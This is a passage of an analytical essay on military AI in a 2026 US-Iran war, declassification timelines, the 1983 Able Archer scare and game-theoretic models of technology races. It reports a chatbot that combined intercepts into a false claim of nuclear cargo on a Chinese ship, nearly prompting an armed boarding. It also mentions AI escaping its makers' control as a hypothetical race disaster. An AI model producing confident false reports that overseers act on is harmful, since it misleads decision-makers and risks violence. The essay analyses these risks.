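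Claude's contribution is even more uncertain. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) calls it an add-on, because Maven could combine data and assess bomb damage before language models existed. An anonymous official quoted by CSIS credited language models with making targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. Which account is right matters to a rival because the Pentagon has since removed Claude from Maven. If Defense One is right, the force that fought in March has lost little capability, but if the official is right, its targeting may have become much slower, unless the replacement models work as well.

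The Pentagon also withheld some details. It reported that use of Maven had peaked at about 20 billion tokens a day (tokens are the fragments of text that language models read and write), but it declined to give specific examples from Iran, according to Breaking Defense's *'Insatiable appetite' for AI*. The token count shows how much Maven was used but not what it was used for. Cooper's public hearing before the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) in May followed a classified one.

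Some tools stayed secret while in use. On 12 May, more than ten weeks into the war, the head of Air Force Special Operations Command, Lieutenant General Michael Conley, told senators about an AI system that had helped drones and crewed aircraft avoid Iranian threats since the first day (Seck, 2026, *AI tool has 'saved a lot of aircraft' in Epic Fury*). Iranian gunners may have noticed that they were missing their targets, but they could not have known why.

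### What Chinese and Russian observers concluded

On the day of Cooper's video, China's defence ministry warned against relying too heavily on AI in decisions to kill. *PLA Watch #18* (Morris, Gao and Cheng, 2026) called the warning hypocritical because the PLA's own writers treat AI as central to future war. Six weeks later, on 23 April, a commentary in PLA Daily said that the war had "demonstrated and validated" the military value of AI and urged the PLA to adopt it faster. According to Liu, in *Iran war shows 'strategic value' of AI for China's military*, the commentary described the conflict as the first to use AI in every stage of operations, from analysing intelligence to assessing the results.

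PLA researchers were more discriminating in the articles that Breaking Defense's *What China's PLA says it is learning from the Iran war* (2026) surveys. Kuang Lasheng of the Academy of Military Science credited much of the American speed to years of spying, mapping and rehearsal. The strikes were most numerous on the first day, which fits this explanation. Kuang also warned that powerful algorithms produce little of value from outdated information. Writers at the National University of Defense Technology studied Maven and argued that AI should be used throughout the process of finding and striking targets.

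Chinese scholars outside the PLA wrote more about American weakness. Liao, Tang and colleagues' *美以伊战争* (2026), a symposium in the journal *Modern International Relations*, was published while the war's outcome was still undecided. In it, Tang Zhichao of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences listed the first large-scale use of AI in war among the conflict's main features, but concluded that the myth of American military power had been broken in Iran. Chen Wenxin, who heads American studies at a think tank linked to the Ministry of State Security, stressed that American interceptors cost over a hundred times as much as the drones they shot down. Zhou's *8 Takeaways from the US-Iran War* (2026) argued that Iran had offset American technology with cheap drones, commercial satellite pictures and basic cyber tools.

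These judgements are compatible, because AI may have helped the Americans hit a great many targets without bringing down the Iranian government or keeping the Strait of Hormuz open. Chinese academics have political reasons to play up American failure, but *미국-이란 전쟁 분석*, published by the Korea Institute for Defense Analyses in South Korea, an American ally, reached a similar conclusion, that Iran's dispersed command and cheap drones had offset the American lead in AI.

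It is less clear whether Beijing has revised its view of the military balance. *150 Days of Iran War* (2026), from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, argues that the war weakened American deterrence and strengthened hawks in China. But almost all of the ten specialists whom Wikistrat (2026) surveyed in April thought the war had not made a Chinese move against Taiwan more likely. The articles in the Breaking Defense survey mostly confirm ideas that the PLA already held, and they do not prove that it has changed its doctrine or its purchases. The evidence suggests only that Chinese analysts became more confident in military AI and less impressed by American staying power. After 1991, such opinions took almost two years to become a strategy, so the lack of a new strategy in 2026 is weak evidence that Beijing's view has stayed the same.

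Russian public comment on the American use of AI was more limited. On 5 March the state news agency TASS relayed the Washington Post leak in *US uses AI to identify targets in preparation for operation against Iran*. The article described Maven as an air traffic control platform based on Claude, which is wrong on both counts. Russian intelligence officers surely knew better, but the mistake shows how a leak can become less accurate as others repeat it. Russia's conduct in Ukraine is a better guide to what its commanders have learned. They have set up a separate branch for uncrewed forces, and their troops control drones through long fibre-optic cables, which jamming cannot affect.

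### Does use give the advantage away?

A common argument for secrecy is that a weapon becomes less effective once the enemy has seen it work. The drone war in Ukraine largely supports this. Jamming made radio-controlled drones less reliable, so each side turned to automated guidance or cables, which the other then studied in the wreckage. Stealth stayed effective much longer. Serbian forces did not shoot down an F-117 until March 1999, eight years after the Gulf War, and stealth aircraft are still in service.

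Maven is probably more like stealth than like a drone's radio link, in that knowing about it does not make it easy to copy or counter. The PLA hardly needed the Iran war to learn the basic idea, since researchers at its Rocket Force university had already described a similar system that would combine drone video, satellite images and intercepted signals. Building one depends on data, training and connections between units, which a rival cannot get from a congressional hearing. The published accounts also reveal little about what would fool the software.

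Use in war reveals what military AI depends on. Iran struck commercial data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain early in the war, according to Stanley, and in May a think tank linked to China's Ministry of State Security described the data centres that support military AI as physical targets. The campaign also showed how fast American forces use up interceptors and other munitions. Fulcrum's *US War Against Iran Gives Beijing Intelligence Dividend* calls the campaign a "live stress-test" that no simulation could match. The United States seems to have revealed more about its stocks and supply lines than about its algorithms.

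### Success against a weaker enemy

The war with Iran was a poor test of how AI-enabled warfare would work against China. Strikes in June 2025 had already badly damaged Iran's air defences, and Iran could not threaten American satellites and command posts as China could. Yet Stanley told Congress that the question was no longer whether AI-enabled warfare works, but how to extend it to over three million users.

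The bargaining example shows why it matters who is misled by such a victory. Suppose A's AI system performs very well against a weak third country but would make no difference against B, which can jam it. A's true chance of beating B is 50%, but anyone who assumes the system would work as well against B thinks it is 75%. As before, the prize is worth 100 and each side loses 10 by fighting.

| | A believes 75% | A believes 50% |
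|---|---|---|
| B believes 75% | Deals from 65 to 85 | Deals from 40 to 85 |
| B believes 50% | No deal | Deals from 40 to 60 |

If the victory misleads both sides, they can still settle, though B gives up more than it needs to. War follows if the victory misleads A but not B. Public statements in 2026 are closer to the second case: American officials say the technology has proved itself, while Chinese scholars say the American myth is broken. These statements are not a reliable guide to private estimates, since Stanley was asking Congress for money and the Chinese scholars were writing for a political audience. But if leaders on both sides believe what their officials and scholars publish, the Iran war has widened the gap between their estimates.

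The American success against Iraq in the Gulf War, by contrast, was good evidence about how a war with China would go, because China in 1991 was weaker in the air than Iraq. The American and Chinese governments could therefore draw the same conclusion from it.

### Failures that the owner can repair

In the best-known failure of the Iran campaign, a Tomahawk missile hit a girls' school in Minab and killed 175 people. According to Defense One, the Pentagon's preliminary investigation found that the building had once been part of the military base next door. A fence had separated the two since some time between 2013 and 2016, but the Defense Intelligence Agency apparently missed the change. Defense One concludes that Maven let planners produce targets faster than people could check them.

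The Pentagon could fix much of the fault behind the school strike by updating its records and adding a check, without changing the models. A rival that still took the strike as evidence that American AI targeting is unreliable would then underrate the system. PLA researchers seem to have avoided this mistake so far, since they blame stale data for such errors and do not dismiss the technology. The Americans have also noticed their shortage of interceptors. Stanley called firing a multi-million-dollar missile at a $20,000 drone "a losing equation" and described plans for cheaper weapons. Building factories takes longer than updating records, so the shortage will probably last for years.

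After the Soviet Union's clumsy invasion of Finland in 1939, German staff officers made the classic mistake of this kind by judging the Red Army no match for a modern force. The Soviets then reorganised and brought in better tanks, including the T-34, which surprised the Germans when they invaded in 1941. The Red Army did suffer terrible defeats that summer, so the German estimate was not absurd, but the officers had not accounted for how much an army can change after a public humiliation.

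Rivals do not see every failure when it happens, either. According to War on the Rocks (2026), Washington and Beijing came close to war during the Iran campaign over a false AI-generated intelligence report. Satellites watching the Gulf could not have recorded that failure.

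## Declassified files and leaks

The public learned of that false report within about six months because people who knew about it told CNN. Otherwise, the documents might have stayed secret until the end of 2051, and officials could have withheld them even longer.

### How American files come out

When American officials classify a document, they can set a release date up to 25 years away. If they set none, the limit is ten years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Procedures for Declassifying Intelligence of Public Interest* (2025). Under the White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2010), historically valuable records that are still secret after 25 years lose their classification on 31 December of that year, even if no one has reviewed them.

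An agency head can exempt information from automatic release on nine grounds, including the identity of human sources, intelligence methods still in use, and state-of-the-art technology in American weapons. Agencies must release most exempted records after 50 years. They can keep a record secret for 75 years if it would identify a human source or reveal key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction, and for longer if an appeals panel agrees. Automatic release began under a 1995 order, but later orders postponed its deadlines and added exemptions. David found in *Can We Finally See Those Records?* that relatively few high-level records had reached the public.

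Americans can also ask an agency to review a particular document for declassification and can appeal to the panel if the agency refuses to release it. They can instead request the document under the Freedom of Information Act and sue if the agency refuses, but the act exempts properly classified information, so they have to argue that the document no longer needs protection.

The US president can release a file at once. In the summer of 2026, President Trump said that the official Bill Pulte could declassify "whatever" he wanted. A former official warned that someone who did not mind "blowing up cyber exploits" could declassify a lot (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump says Pulte can declassify ‘whatever’ he wants*). A foreign government should read such a release much as it reads an announcement, because a politician has chosen what to include.

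China and Russia release far less. Chinese law opens many state archives after 25 years, but archivists can withhold anything that touches on security. The foreign ministry has also closed most of the diplomatic files it opened in the 2000s. Russia normally limits secrecy to 30 years, but in 2014 a government commission extended it by another 30 for many Soviet security service files.

These delays are very long by the standards of AI. The Pentagon had just installed a version of Gemini in August 2026, and the 25-year limit for paperwork on that version falls at the end of 2051. A model updated weekly would have gone through about 1,300 versions by then. Under the June 2026 order that Lennett described, the NSA uses classified tests to decide which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". This year's test results will probably be of only historical interest by the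 time a Chinese analyst can read them.

### The Soviet search for signs of war

The files on the autumn of 1983 show how long a government can take to learn that it has frightened its rival. In 1981 the KGB, then led by Yuri Andropov, began an intelligence effort called RYAN, from the Russian words for "nuclear missile attack". KGB officers abroad looked for signs that the West was preparing a surprise strike. Andropov became the Soviet leader in 1982.

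RYAN also had a computer model. *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) describes a database of 40,000 weighted military, political and economic factors, including reports from agents. The model compared Soviet and American power, and officials used the results to help judge whether and when the United States would attack. By 1984, its estimate of Soviet power was 45% of the American level.

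Even if that number was right, it could not show that an attack was coming. A wide capability gap makes war more likely only if the stronger side wants something it would fight for, and the United States had no plan to attack. The reports fed into the model were also unreliable. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who spied for Britain, later said that his colleagues sent in alarming information because Moscow had asked for it, though they did not believe it.

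It is unclear how much Soviet leaders relied on the computer. Markus Wolf, who ran East Germany's foreign intelligence service, was doubtful when he heard about it and said that Soviet plans for computers did not always become reality.

### Able Archer

From 2 to 11 November 1983, NATO staff held Able Archer 83, their annual exercise to practise the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. According to a British report quoted by the National Security Archive (2025), NATO had substantially changed its procedures and message formats that year. In earlier exercises the imaginary forces had been on general alert from the start, but this time messages raised them to it in steps from normal readiness, as might happen before a real war.

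Other features could have worried someone listening in. In the wider series of manoeuvres, 170 flights brought 19,000 American soldiers to Europe under radio silence. Some aircraft taxied out of their hangars carrying realistic dummy warheads.

The Soviet Union sent up more than 36 intelligence flights, far more than during previous exercises. From 4 to 10 November, the Warsaw Pact suspended all other military flights, probably to keep as many aircraft as possible ready for combat. Helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them.

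Washington noticed little of this at the time. The Defense Intelligence Agency took a week to report that the aircraft had stopped flying, and no President's Daily Brief during the exercise mentioned it or the Soviet response. In Germany, Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe, saw evidence of the Soviet alert and decided not to raise the readiness of American forces. If he had, Soviet commanders might have thought their fears were confirmed.

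### The review of 1990

In 1984 US intelligence agencies concluded that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent war. British officials were more worried, but some Americans suspected them of using the war scare to make President Reagan tone down his rhetoric. The State Department then gave NATO allies a version of the American estimate that left out Able Archer.

Reagan seems to have had mixed views. A week after the exercise, he wrote in his diary that the Soviets were so "paranoid about being attacked" that someone should tell them the United States had no such intention. In June 1984, after reading a CIA memorandum on Soviet preparations, he called the events "really scary". But Robert McFarlane, his national security adviser, later recalled that Reagan thought the Soviets were either strangely paranoid or pretending to be afraid.

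Perroots protested the official conclusion in a letter as he retired in January 1989. The letter led the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers with access to secret files, to investigate. Its 94-page report of February 1990 drew on hundreds of documents and more than 75 interviews. The board had little doubt that the Soviets had been genuinely worried, and thought that at least some of their forces had been preparing to pre-empt or answer a NATO nuclear strike. It concluded that the United States might have put relations on a "hair trigger" without meaning to, and that intelligence reports to the president had understated the risk. It praised Perroots's decision but called it "fortuitous, if ill-informed".

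The board's most useful criticism was that analysts knew the United States would not start a war and assumed that Soviet leaders, who had no direct knowledge of American intentions, would believe this too.

The National Security Archive requested the report in 2004 and received it in October 2015, with almost all the signals intelligence blacked out. The report was due for release about ten weeks later anyway under the 25-year rule, although agencies could have claimed exemptions.

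Governments can also remove files they have already published. In February 2021 the State Department printed Perroots's letter in its official history of American foreign policy. By law, that history must be "thorough, accurate, and reliable", according to Bunk's *State Department Erases 15 Pages of Nuclear History*. In 2024 an appeals court allowed the CIA to withhold the original letter, and the department later removed 15 pages on Able Archer from the history without announcing it. The Archive reposted them in November 2025. Since anyone could have downloaded the pages for several years, removing them can hardly have kept anything from Moscow.

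### How close was war?

Several historians think the danger was much smaller than the board believed. Simon Miles argued in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), largely from East European archives, that Soviet bloc officials knew Able Archer was an exercise and that RYAN was still in its early stages. Mark Kramer has argued that the records of the Politburo, the Soviet Union's top decision-making body, contain no sign that its members feared an attack that autumn. The CIA also had doubts, writing in a later report, published by the National Security Archive, that it did not know how far Soviet officials had used the scare for their own ends.

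A Soviet military journal from February 1984 supports the board's view. It complained that NATO's 1983 exercises were so realistic that they were hard to tell from preparations for a large attack. But the journal was written for officers, and its editors had their own reasons to encourage vigilance.

The two sides may partly be describing different people. Air force commanders in East Germany and Poland could have prepared their nuclear weapons as a precaution while leaders in Moscow thought an attack unlikely. There is strong evidence for the alert but little evidence that anyone in the Kremlin was close to ordering a strike. The Russian General Staff's files might settle the matter, but they remain closed more than 40 years later.

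### Perimeter and Sentient

Perimeter, a Soviet nuclear retaliation system that resembled the doomsday machine in the film Dr. Strangelove, went on duty in 1985. Soviet leaders could switch it on in a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and it lost contact with the high command, authority to retaliate passed to a small group of officers in a deep bunker. The system was only semi-automatic because those officers still had to launch special rockets, which would fly across the country and radio launch orders to the surviving missiles.

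Outsiders learned about Perimeter from the press, not from an archive, when Bruce Blair, an American nuclear expert who had talked to Soviet insiders, described it in The New York Times in October 1993. For eight years before that, an American planner who thought that killing the Soviet leadership would prevent retaliation could have been badly wrong without knowing it. The head of Russia's missile forces confirmed in 2011 that Perimeter still existed.

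Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet officer who had worked on systems like Perimeter, thought it was partly meant to calm Soviet leaders. They could wait to see whether a warning was false, because retaliation would follow even if they died. If so, the system had some value even while the Americans did not know about it.

The National Reconnaissance Office, which runs America's spy satellites, has a programme called Sentient that uses AI to combine data from many sources, look for unusual activity and suggest where satellites should point next. The office was asking for ideas for the programme by 2010, and by 2019 it had released heavily censored documents, which Sarah Scoles described in The Verge. The documents give Sentient's purpose but don't show how often its suggestions are right. A Chinese missile crew could learn from them that unusual movements attract attention, but not which movements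 Sentient would miss.

### A chatbot and a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an analyst at US Special Operations Command gave a chatbot intelligence about the cargo of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident on CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. According to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, the chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn this conclusion into a standard intelligence report and sent it out.

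The report looked like any other, so commanders had no obvious reason to doubt it. Aircraft were already in the air and armed teams were preparing to board the ship when officials examined the report more closely and found the mistake. They called off the operation, and the ship continued its voyage, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

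One source told CNN that the report "almost started a war". That may be too strong, since Beijing could have answered a boarding with protests. In 1993 the United States wrongly accused another Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American warships followed it for weeks, inspectors in a Saudi port found nothing, and the dispute ended without violence. But China had agreed to that inspection and had a much weaker navy then. An armed boarding during a war would have been riskier, especially if the crew had resisted.

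The *Yinhe* case also shows that intelligence agencies could make this kind of mistake without a chatbot. AI seems to have made it quicker to produce a bad report that looked professional. CNN's sources said the US military had no single set of rules for checking AI-generated information before acting on it.

Much about the episode remains unknown, including what the ship was carrying and whether the chatbot was a commercial product. The Pentagon told The Daily Beast that it did not comment on specific intelligence reports but was committed to verifying them rigorously (*Pentagon Pete’s AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*). Three Democratic senators have asked for inspectors general, the government's internal watchdogs, to have unrestricted access to the case (Gulf News, *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*). An inquiry by inspectors general could establish the facts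 decades before the files are due for release.

### What China could have known

Chinese officials could have asked the ship's owner, who presumably knew what was on board, and shown that the American report was false. But they probably did not know that the report existed.

China might have noticed some of the military preparations. A Chinese company said it had followed more than 100 American warships and dozens of aircraft in the weeks before the war, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). American officials doubted that such companies could penetrate stealth communications. Even perfect tracking would have shown only that aircraft were flying near a ship in a region full of military aircraft, and not why they were flying there.

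Beijing knew in general terms that the Americans were using AI, since its defence ministry had criticised them for it in March. But if American troops had boarded the ship, Chinese leaders who knew that the cargo was harmless would have had good reason to think that Washington had invented an excuse. They would have had little reason to believe an American apology that blamed a chatbot, because a government that had seized the ship on purpose could say the same thing. The United States would have wanted to keep secret the intercepts and computer records that might have supported the apology.

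Two days after the story broke, Global Times' *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* relied on CNN for its account of the episode. This is consistent with Beijing first learning of it from the press. But if Chinese spies had already discovered it, their government would have had good reason to keep that quiet.

### What old files can teach

| Secret | When | How the public got a substantial account | Delay | Still unknown or withheld |
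|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet alert during Able Archer | 1983 | Release of the 1990 review | 32 years | Most of the intercepts and the Soviet high command's files |
| Perimeter | In service from 1985 | A scholar who talked to insiders | 8 years | The official files |
| Sentient | Under way by 2010 | Censored documents | About 9 years | Its accuracy |
| False report on the Chinese ship | 2026 | Anonymous sources | About 6 months | The cargo, the chatbot and the report itself |

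Old files can improve how armed forces behave. An officer planning a nuclear exercise can learn from Able Archer that new message formats and radio silence may look like preparations for war. By the spring of 1984, some American officials had drawn such lessons from secret reports and thought it wise to tell the Soviet Union about nuclear exercises in advance. Public release mainly helped everyone else, including historians who could test the board's conclusions and officers who had never had access to its report.

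Declassified files also show how far off past estimates were. The history of the missile gap is a reason to be less confident in any estimate of China's military AI, but it doesn't show whether today's estimate is too high or too low.

Late release cannot correct an estimate while it still matters. The 1990 review was released almost 24 years after the Soviet Union dissolved. Satellite photographs of the Soviet Union ended the belief in a missile gap, and Reagan heard about Soviet fears within months because Gordievsky was passing them on. In the bargaining example, B needs to know about A's AI system before making its final offer, so reading about it 25 years later would not prevent the war.

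Washington releases far more records than Beijing or Moscow, so American officers can learn much less about how Chinese or Russian leaders handled a crisis than their counterparts can learn about American leaders.

### What an AI system must leave behind

The 1990 board could reconstruct the events of 1983 because people had kept documents and could still answer questions about them. An investigator cannot question a chatbot in the same way. If asked why it misidentified a cargo, it will produce a new explanation, which may sound plausible without describing how it made the error.

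A later review of a case like the Chinese ship would therefore need:

- the analyst's exact prompts and any files that went with them
- the name, version and settings of the model
- the documents and intercepts it drew on, as they stood that day
- its full answers, before anyone edited them
- a record of who checked the report, what they checked and who acted on it.

The agency would also have to keep a working copy of the model, since an updated version might answer differently. Even then, asking the question again once might not be enough, because chatbots can give different answers to the same prompt. If a model makes a certain mistake 5% of the time, an investigator who asks ten times has a 60% chance of never seeing it. The investigator would need 59 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

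The amount of material is also a problem. TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* reports that more than 1.3 million people had used GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform, and had entered tens of millions of prompts in five months. Reviewing 50 million prompts at one minute each would take one person more than 400 working years. Agencies will have to choose what to keep. Automatic release covers only records of permanent historical value, and agencies can eventually destroy the rest. Before the aircraft took off, a question about a ship's manifest might have seemed too ordinary to save.

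AI models are harder to redact than paper documents. An official can black out a spy's name in a report, but if a model has learned the name from classified training data, nobody can easily find and remove it. An agency might have to keep the whole model secret for as long as the spy needs protection.

If the analyst used a commercial chatbot, the company may also have records. Lyngaas reports in *A Chinese official's use of ChatGPT accidentally revealed a global intimidation operation* that OpenAI uncovered a Chinese campaign to intimidate dissidents abroad after a Chinese law enforcement official used ChatGPT like a diary. American logs would be just as revealing to a foreign spy, because the prompts an investigator needs to explain the false report would also show Beijing which ships American analysts were watching and what they had intercepted.

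## When better information makes a race more dangerous

Accurate information about each other's strength usually helps two states settle a dispute, but it can make both more reckless when they are racing to build a dangerous new technology. Emery-Xu and colleagues studied this with a mathematical model in which two states compete to finish first and can gain speed by neglecting safety.

The danger in the model is a disaster caused by the technology, not a war. For example, an AI system might escape its makers' control, or a laboratory might leak a pathogen, as a secret Soviet weapons plant at Sverdlovsk leaked anthrax in 1979. The model assumes that a disaster would hurt both states equally.

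### The rules of the race

Each state starts with a capability, x, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a maximum, μ. Capability stands for things like money and scientific talent, and a state cannot change it during the race. Each state then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). Safety slows the work down, so a state's performance is x − s.

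Only the winner gets to use the technology, which works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A state receives 1 if it wins and the technology works, 1 − η if its rival wins and the technology works, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here η (eta) stands for enmity. At η = 0.9, a rival's success is worth only 0.1, barely better than a disaster.

The better performer does not always win. Its chance of winning is 1/(1 + e^(−m × lead)), where the lead is the difference in performance. The variable m is decisiveness, or how strongly a small lead raises the chance of winning. Both sides have an equal chance when m is 0, but even a tiny lead makes winning almost certain when m is very large.

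The model compares three conditions. With no information, neither state knows its own capability or its rival's. With private information, each state knows only its own. With public information, each state knows both.

Most of this design comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), which models teams racing to build the first powerful AI. In their model, the best performer always wins. Its most surprising result was that teams generally take more risks when they know more about their own and one another's capabilities. Emery-Xu and colleagues added luck to the model, which changes this result.

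### Close rivals and distant rivals

Suppose luck plays no part in the race, both capabilities are public, and the leader is ahead by a gap of Δ. To overtake, the laggard must set its safety more than Δ below the leader's. If the leader's safety is s, overtaking is worth just under s − Δ to the laggard, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − η)s. The laggard therefore does better by overtaking whenever s is above Δ/η, so the leader sets its safety at Δ/η, or at 1 if the gap is larger than η.

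With η = 0.9, a leader ahead by 0.9 can take every precaution, but a leader ahead by only 0.09 sets its safety at 0.1, so its technology causes a disaster nine times in ten.

A state that knows only its own capability, x, cannot respond to the gap between itself and its rivals. It chooses a safety level of x/(η + 1), up to a maximum of 1. Strong states are therefore more careful, because they will probably win anyway, while weak states take more risk.

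| Leader's capability | Laggard's capability | Chance of disaster, private information | Chance of disaster, public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.50 | 0.50 | 21% | 0% |
| 1.50 | 1.41 | 21% | 90% |
| 0.50 | 0.05 | 74% | 50% |

Public information about military AI capabilities reassures rivals when one is far ahead in the race, but alarms them when they are close. Whether it helps on average therefore depends on how often rivals are close.

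To get the average risk with public information, multiply the chance of disaster at each gap, 1 − Δ/η, by the likelihood of that gap, and add up the results. The answer is η/μ − η²/(3μ²), provided μ is at least η. With private information, the average risk is (η + 1)²/(3μ²) if μ is at least η + 1, and 1 − 2μ/(3(η + 1)) if it is smaller. With no information, it is 1 − μ/(2η), or zero once μ reaches 2η. For η = 0.9, the formulas give these risks:

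| Maximum capability, μ | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 65% | 63% |
| 1.44 | 20% | 49% | 49% |
| 2 | 0% | 30% | 38% |
| 5 | 0% | 5% | 17% |

Cutting safety can add at most 1 to performance, so it matters less when capabilities vary widely. Risk therefore falls as μ, the range of capabilities, rises, but it falls more slowly with public information than with private information. Armstrong and colleagues explain that a privately informed winner takes big risks only if it is weak, and a weak state wins only if its rival is weak too. The chance that both are weak shrinks quickly as μ grows. With public information, the winner takes big risks if the two states are close in capability, which remains fairly common.

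The states are safest when they do not even know their own strength. Each then thinks it has an even chance of winning, so it has less reason to gamble than a state that knows it is weak.

Openness also helps much more when enmity (η) is 0.5 than when it is 0.9. At η = 0.5 and μ = 1, the risk is 42% with public information and 56% with private information. A laggard that minds losing less is less tempted to overtake, and the leader can relax with a smaller lead.

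### How luck changes the result

When luck matters, cutting safety raises the chance of winning by less. The payoffs in the model imply that two states that both know their capabilities are equal will each choose a safety level of 2/(mη), up to a maximum of 1.

| Decisiveness, m | Chance that a performance lead of 0.2 wins | Chance of disaster between known equals, η = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0% |
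| 2 | 60% | 0% |
| 6 | 77% | 63% |
| 20 | 98% | 89% |

Two states that know they are equally capable are the most dangerous pair in a decisive race, but they quickly become more careful as luck starts to matter. When each state knows only its own capability, most of the risk comes from weak states, which change their behavior more slowly.

In the main published example, with μ = 1.44 and η = 0.9, private information is riskier than public information until m reaches about 6. Above that, public information is riskier, but the difference almost disappears as m grows without limit and both risks approach 49.5%. At these values of μ and η, secrecy therefore reduces risk only in fairly decisive races, and only slightly in the most decisive ones. The reduction is larger at μ = 2, where secrecy lowers the risk by 8 percentage points in the limit.

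Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that a race becomes more decisive as scientists learn which steps remain. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries were still publishing work on fission. By 1942 the Americans could forecast fairly well when they would have a bomb. They spent heavily and tested one in 1945, although the physicist Edward Teller had feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere.

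The example fits only loosely. Calculations before the test had shown that Teller's fear was very unlikely to come true, and the United States was fighting a world war, which was reason enough to hurry. It also overestimated Germany, which had decided in 1942 against a full-scale bomb project.

### Missiles, Sputnik and South Africa

Emery-Xu and colleagues also test the model against later races. They treat the missile race of the late 1950s as a case of private information and a large gap. The United States rushed because it thought it was far behind, and they argue it might not have if Moscow had proved its real strength.

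That may be right, but the model does not include the kind of error behind the missile gap. In the model, a privately informed state does not know its rival's capability, but it knows the true range of possibilities and nobody lies to it. Khrushchev lied about Soviet capability, and the United States was ahead. The United States also responded by building more missiles, which is different from building them less safely.

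Emery-Xu and colleagues use Sputnik as their example of public information and a small gap. They say the launch, in October 1957, caught American policymakers by surprise. Eisenhower, who had not been in a hurry, then gave the American satellite programme higher priority. An American launch failed in December, and another succeeded at the end of January.

CIA's *Sputnik* (2017), which announced the release of declassified files on the satellite, said that the launch stunned the public and the press but not the US government. An intelligence agency has an obvious interest in saying so, but its warnings from the time support the claim. According to CIA records, its analysts alerted Eisenhower to the Soviet programme as early as 1955 and reported in June 1957 that a launch was imminent. VOA, the US government broadcaster, reported that officials had known the satellite could be in orbit by the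 end of the year.

Eisenhower's government therefore knew much of what mattered about Soviet capability before the launch and did not race. In October, voters, journalists and foreign governments learned it too. Sputnik is good evidence that a public demonstration can start a race, but the likely cause was political embarrassment, which the model does not include. A government may be able to tolerate an unwelcome fact about a rival as long as it stays secret.

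Emery-Xu and colleagues use South Africa as an example of a small gap between rivals that secrecy kept from causing a race. South Africa worked on nuclear weapons in secret from 1971, completed its first usable bomb in 1979, and had built five more by 1990. It then dismantled all six. They argue that South Africa's rivals did not race because they did not know how far behind they were.

However, South Africa's nuclear programme was only partly hidden. The United States was suspicious enough to stop supplying nuclear fuel, and in August 1977 the Soviet Union told Washington that it had spotted a test site in the Kalahari Desert. Secrecy may have spared South Africa some punishment, but the case is weak evidence about close rivals, because the superpowers were far ahead of South Africa and its neighbours could not have built a bomb even if they had known everything.

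### What the model leaves out

The model's laggard is less cautious than the historical examples suggest. Without luck and at η = 0.9, it never sets its safety above 0.1, however far behind it is. This does no harm in the model because the laggard always loses and never uses the technology, but a real losing state may run dangerous tests of its own. If the loser's safety counted for half of the total and neither state changed its behaviour, the chance of disaster at a large public gap would rise from zero to 45%. Emery-Xu and colleagues extend the model to cover this case and find that overall risk rises, partly because each state gets less of the benefit of its own precautions.

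*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a related model of states deciding when to deploy risky technology, also finds that a very hostile laggard will cut corners if it is fairly close to the leader, but that the shared risk falls if the laggard catches up completely. So the claim that equality is dangerous depends on the model's assumptions about the race.

Another strong assumption is that capability is fixed. Emery-Xu and colleagues defend it by arguing that such races are too short for a state to increase its military budget much. But competition over AI has already lasted for years, and states have used the time to build data centres and restrict each other's access to chips.

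The model also leaves out espionage. If the laggard in the first row of the capability table stole enough technology to cut the gap from 1 to 0.09, and both sides knew it, the chance of disaster would rise from zero to 90%. Emery-Xu and colleagues mention that spying probably sped up the Soviet bomb by a year or two.

Sharing can make a race less dangerous if it never stops. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models companies that publish every advance immediately. No company can then get ahead, so racing brings no commercial prize, and all of them slow to the pace they would have agreed on together. Equal capabilities are dangerous mainly when each side can still pull ahead. Gan admits that real companies publish late and keep some research private, and states are unlikely to share military technology more openly.

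In the Emery-Xu model each state also makes only one choice, so it cannot see what its rival does and respond. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can speed up or slow down at any time, and say their results may also apply to the United States and China. Each firm may hold back as long as the other does. But if a firm can hide its progress for a while, it can speed up and build a lead before its rival reacts. If progress stays hidden for six months and safety research advances at half the firms' top speed, a firm that cheats gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work. Better information makes restraint easier in this model because it shortens the time in which cheating can succeed.

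*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that must each decide when to stop racing for good, without being sure that the other is rational. If information travels very slowly, both may race until disaster. But when the firms trust each other only moderately, somewhat faster information can make the outcome worse, because each prefers to wait until it has seen the other stop. Very fast information removes this problem.

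Finally, a state that loses the race in the Emery-Xu model accepts its loss. A real government that learned it was hopelessly behind might attack instead, so a publicly known gap could increase the risk of war even while it reduces the risk of an accident. In an online summary, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager advise against relying too heavily on any single model, including theirs.

### How people play the race

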